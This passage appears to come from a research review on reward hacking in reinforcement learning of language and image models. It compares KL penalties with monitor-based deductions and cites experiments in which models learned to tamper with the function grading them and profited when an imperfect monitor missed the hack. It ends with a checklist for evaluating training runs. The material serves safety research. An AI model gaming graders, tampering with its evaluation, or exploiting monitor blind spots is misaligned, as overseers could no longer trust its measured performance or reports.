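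### Where a penalty reduced hacking

Penalties have worked better against exploits that degrade the output broadly. For example, when Ackermann and colleagues used another model to judge math answers, a KL penalty greatly increased true accuracy. Many kinds of bad answer can fool such a judge, so training without a penalty had many ways to go wrong.

Image generation offers similar evidence. In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained FUDOKI, a model that generates images from discrete tokens, with a reward from the GenEval benchmark. GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. An ugly picture can pass these checks, so the researchers also scored the images with several measures of quality and human preference that were not used in training.

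Runs with β = 0.01 and with no penalty both reached a GenEval score of 0.93 after 3,300 steps. The model trained with the penalty did significantly better on most of the other measures. Since the two models scored equally on the rewarded task, slower learning under the penalty cannot explain the difference. However, there was little hacking to prevent. Even without the penalty, the model improved on five of the other measures and lost only a little on a score for aesthetic quality.

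Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, use two reference models. One follows the policy during training, because a fixed reference guides updates poorly as the policy moves away from it. They warn that a reference that follows too closely permits step-by-step drift and can amplify reward hacking, much like the reference resets in language-model training. They therefore add a KL penalty toward the second reference, the original pretrained model, and adjust the penalty's strength according to the reward, so that the model learns quickly at first but has less freedom to exploit the reward later. They report less reward hacking on preference measures that were not part of the reward, but their method changes several things at once, so this result does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

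A loss of image quality, like broken text, tends to affect many tokens in every output, so even a small β can add a large penalty for it. The image studies show that a weak penalty can help preserve general quality, but they are little evidence that it would limit a short, rare strategy such as a coding exploit.

### How a rewarded word takes over

Reward hacking is easier to follow when the exploit is a single word. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote short texts and received a hidden reward for including an arbitrary word that the prompt never mentioned. In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

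| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before RL | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% and was still rising when the run ended at step 100. The data are too limited to establish Prime Intellect's conclusion that RL can amplify any word, however rare, whose probability is above zero. None of the measured base rates is as low as 1 in 10,000. They are also all multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers sampled about 640 stories and saw "Tuesday" once. If so, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and the order of the three rarest words is uncertain.

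Other runs rewarded the word "silver" while the model tried to meet a list of writing rules. At first almost no response contained the word, so the hidden reward hardly varied within a group and gave training little to reinforce. Then, over roughly 20 steps, the share of responses containing the word rose from near zero to about one half. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of reaching that share, as expected for a yes-or-no reward. Finally, nearly every response contained the word, and the variance fell back toward zero.

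The difficulty of the visible task changed how soon this happened.

| How the visible task was scored | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
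| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when the visible task was impossible and slowest when the model could steadily improve at it. Prime Intellect attributes this to the two rewards competing to influence each update. GRPO's normalization would strengthen the effect, because when every response gets the same visible score, only the hidden word makes their rewards differ.

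The researchers tried to block the word "silver" by adding a rule against using the letter "v", but this had the opposite effect. The rule made the visible task harder to improve at, and the model adopted the word anyway. In another run, an instruction not to write about metals also made the word take over sooner, after 41 steps instead of 64. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the same instruction shortened the takeover from 66 steps to 53.

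The description of these experiments gives the batch size and learning rate but no KL coefficient, so they show a rewarded feature becoming more common without showing how much a penalty would slow the increase. If the base rate of "Tuesday" was 0.16%, the odds rule implies that, for a reward gap of 1, a β of about 0.15 would have capped it at half of all stories. One run took about 30 minutes and cost 64 cents, so the experiments could be repeated cheaply with a range of penalties.

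### A rare exploit with a measured base rate

*Steering RL Training*, a project from the MATS research program, measured how often a model attempted a more realistic exploit before and after RL. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems in an environment where a program could interfere with the function that evaluated it. The prompt named this function but did not mention the loophole. Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of responses.

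After 200 steps of GRPO, the model hacked on about 79% of test responses. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also tried to interfere with the evaluation. The original 0.09% counts both kinds of response, so the comparable figure after training is 93%. A model trained without the loophole hardly ever hacked. The researchers used different function names in the tests to check that the model had not just memorized one.

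At the base rate of 0.09%, a hacking attempt would appear about once in every four batches of 256 responses, or about 18 times in the first 80 steps. Hacks began to outnumber correct solutions between steps 80 and 100. A rise from 0.09% to 93% requires a KL divergence of at least 6.3 nats.

The project compared several ways to prevent the hacking, but a KL penalty was not one of them. The most effective method deducted reward from every response that a monitor flagged as a hack. With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed near zero, and the model became better at programming than the one trained without the loophole. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the model still learned to hack in one of three runs. In that run, a hack earned 0.5 points if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it did not. Hacks therefore earned 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary failure.

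Deductions also worked well in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle. They started from the Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned from contaminated data and reduced the reward for a detected hack by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Hacking fell below 20%, with larger deductions working better, and the model continued to improve at the puzzle. Instructions not to edit the tests reduced hacking faster but badly damaged the model's ability to solve puzzles, and the strictest instruction reduced its true success rate to zero.

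Deductions work only against exploits that a detector can recognize. To test how well a KL penalty limits the others, an experiment has to use an exploit with a known, low base rate and vary β over a range where the predicted ceiling changes. The UK AISI runs varied β but described the exploits to the model, and the runs with rarer exploits used no penalty. The LeetCode runs by Deng and colleagues used only very weak penalties. *Steering RL Training* measured a rare exploit but did not vary the penalty. So none of these projects tests how well a strong penalty limits a rare strategic behavior.

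The environment from *Steering RL Training* would suit such a test. Passing earns 3 points more than failing, so with unnormalized rewards and the KL penalty included in the reward, an exploit with a base rate of 0.09% should level off at a rate of 50% with β = 0.43 and 1% with β = 1.24. With β = 1.24, correct solutions could still rise from 20% to about 74% on a problem where the exploit is negligible. Each original run took about three hours on four GPUs, so testing several values of β with several seeds would be practical.

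### Runs in which the exploit never takes hold

Exploitable graders do not always lead to hacking. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven attempts to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to exploit a flawed reward in a word game. All seven failed, including one with no KL penalty. In the original setup, the exploit earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more reward than honest play. A later version raised this advantage to about 1.2, and the model exploited the reward during training but had stopped by the final checkpoint.

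EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that none of the training runs the group could feasibly study produced a high rate of hacking. The group measured hacking as the difference between a secure and an insecure grader's rewards, and this difference rose about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the insecure grader's tests missed.

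A second grader that is not used in training can help measure reward hacking, provided someone reads the responses on which the two graders disagree. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard programming problems, using a flawed grader for the reward and a strict one only for auditing.

The outcome can also vary between runs with identical settings. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs with some intervention ended with either almost no hacking or hacking in 40% to 60% of responses. An average over three seeds could therefore match none of the runs. Three runs without hacking are also weak evidence that the settings prevent it, because the chance of hacking in another run could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Ten such runs lower that limit to 26%.

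### A checklist for judging a run

1. Before training, sample many responses from the reference policy on individual prompts, especially hard ones. Record the rates of both the exploit and correct solutions for each prompt. If the exploit never appears, record the upper limit on its rate instead of zero.

2. Calculate the exploit's ceiling from the actual reward gap, β, normalization, KL estimator and number of reference resets. If the ceiling is near 100%, a low hacking rate at the end of the run is not evidence that the penalty worked.

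3. Test the penalty with a harmless word. For example, take a word with a base rate of 1% and give it a bonus of 0.48 at β = 0.2. With unnormalized rewards and a correct penalty on whole responses, it should level off at about 10%. If it continues to rise, the implementation probably does not match the formula.

4. After training, repeat the measurements on the same prompts with the same sampling settings. The temperature can matter. The contaminated Qwen2.5-7B model from Khalifa and colleagues hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely token, but 85.0% of the time at temperature 1.

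5. Test other tasks as well. After RL on the arithmetic puzzle, the share of hacks among that model's passing solutions to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, was 38%, up from 3% before any of the training.

6. Log the total KL divergence from the original reference over whole responses, separately for each prompt. Compare it with the smallest divergence that could produce the measured rise in the exploit. A much larger total means that most of the change lies elsewhere.

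7. Run at least three seeds at each setting and report every run, not just the average. Check several points during training, because a model may stop hacking and start again.

8. Train a matched set of runs without the penalty, with the same prompts, rewards, seeds and number of responses. If these runs do not hack, the comparison says nothing about the penalty. If they do, compare the two sets at equal success on the intended task and at equal total KL, as well as at the same step.

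9. Train another matched run with the exploit disabled. Any hacking that the detector reports there is a false alarm or a behavior that the exploit's reward did not cause.

10. Read a sample of the final programs and tool calls, including some whose written reasoning looks honest.
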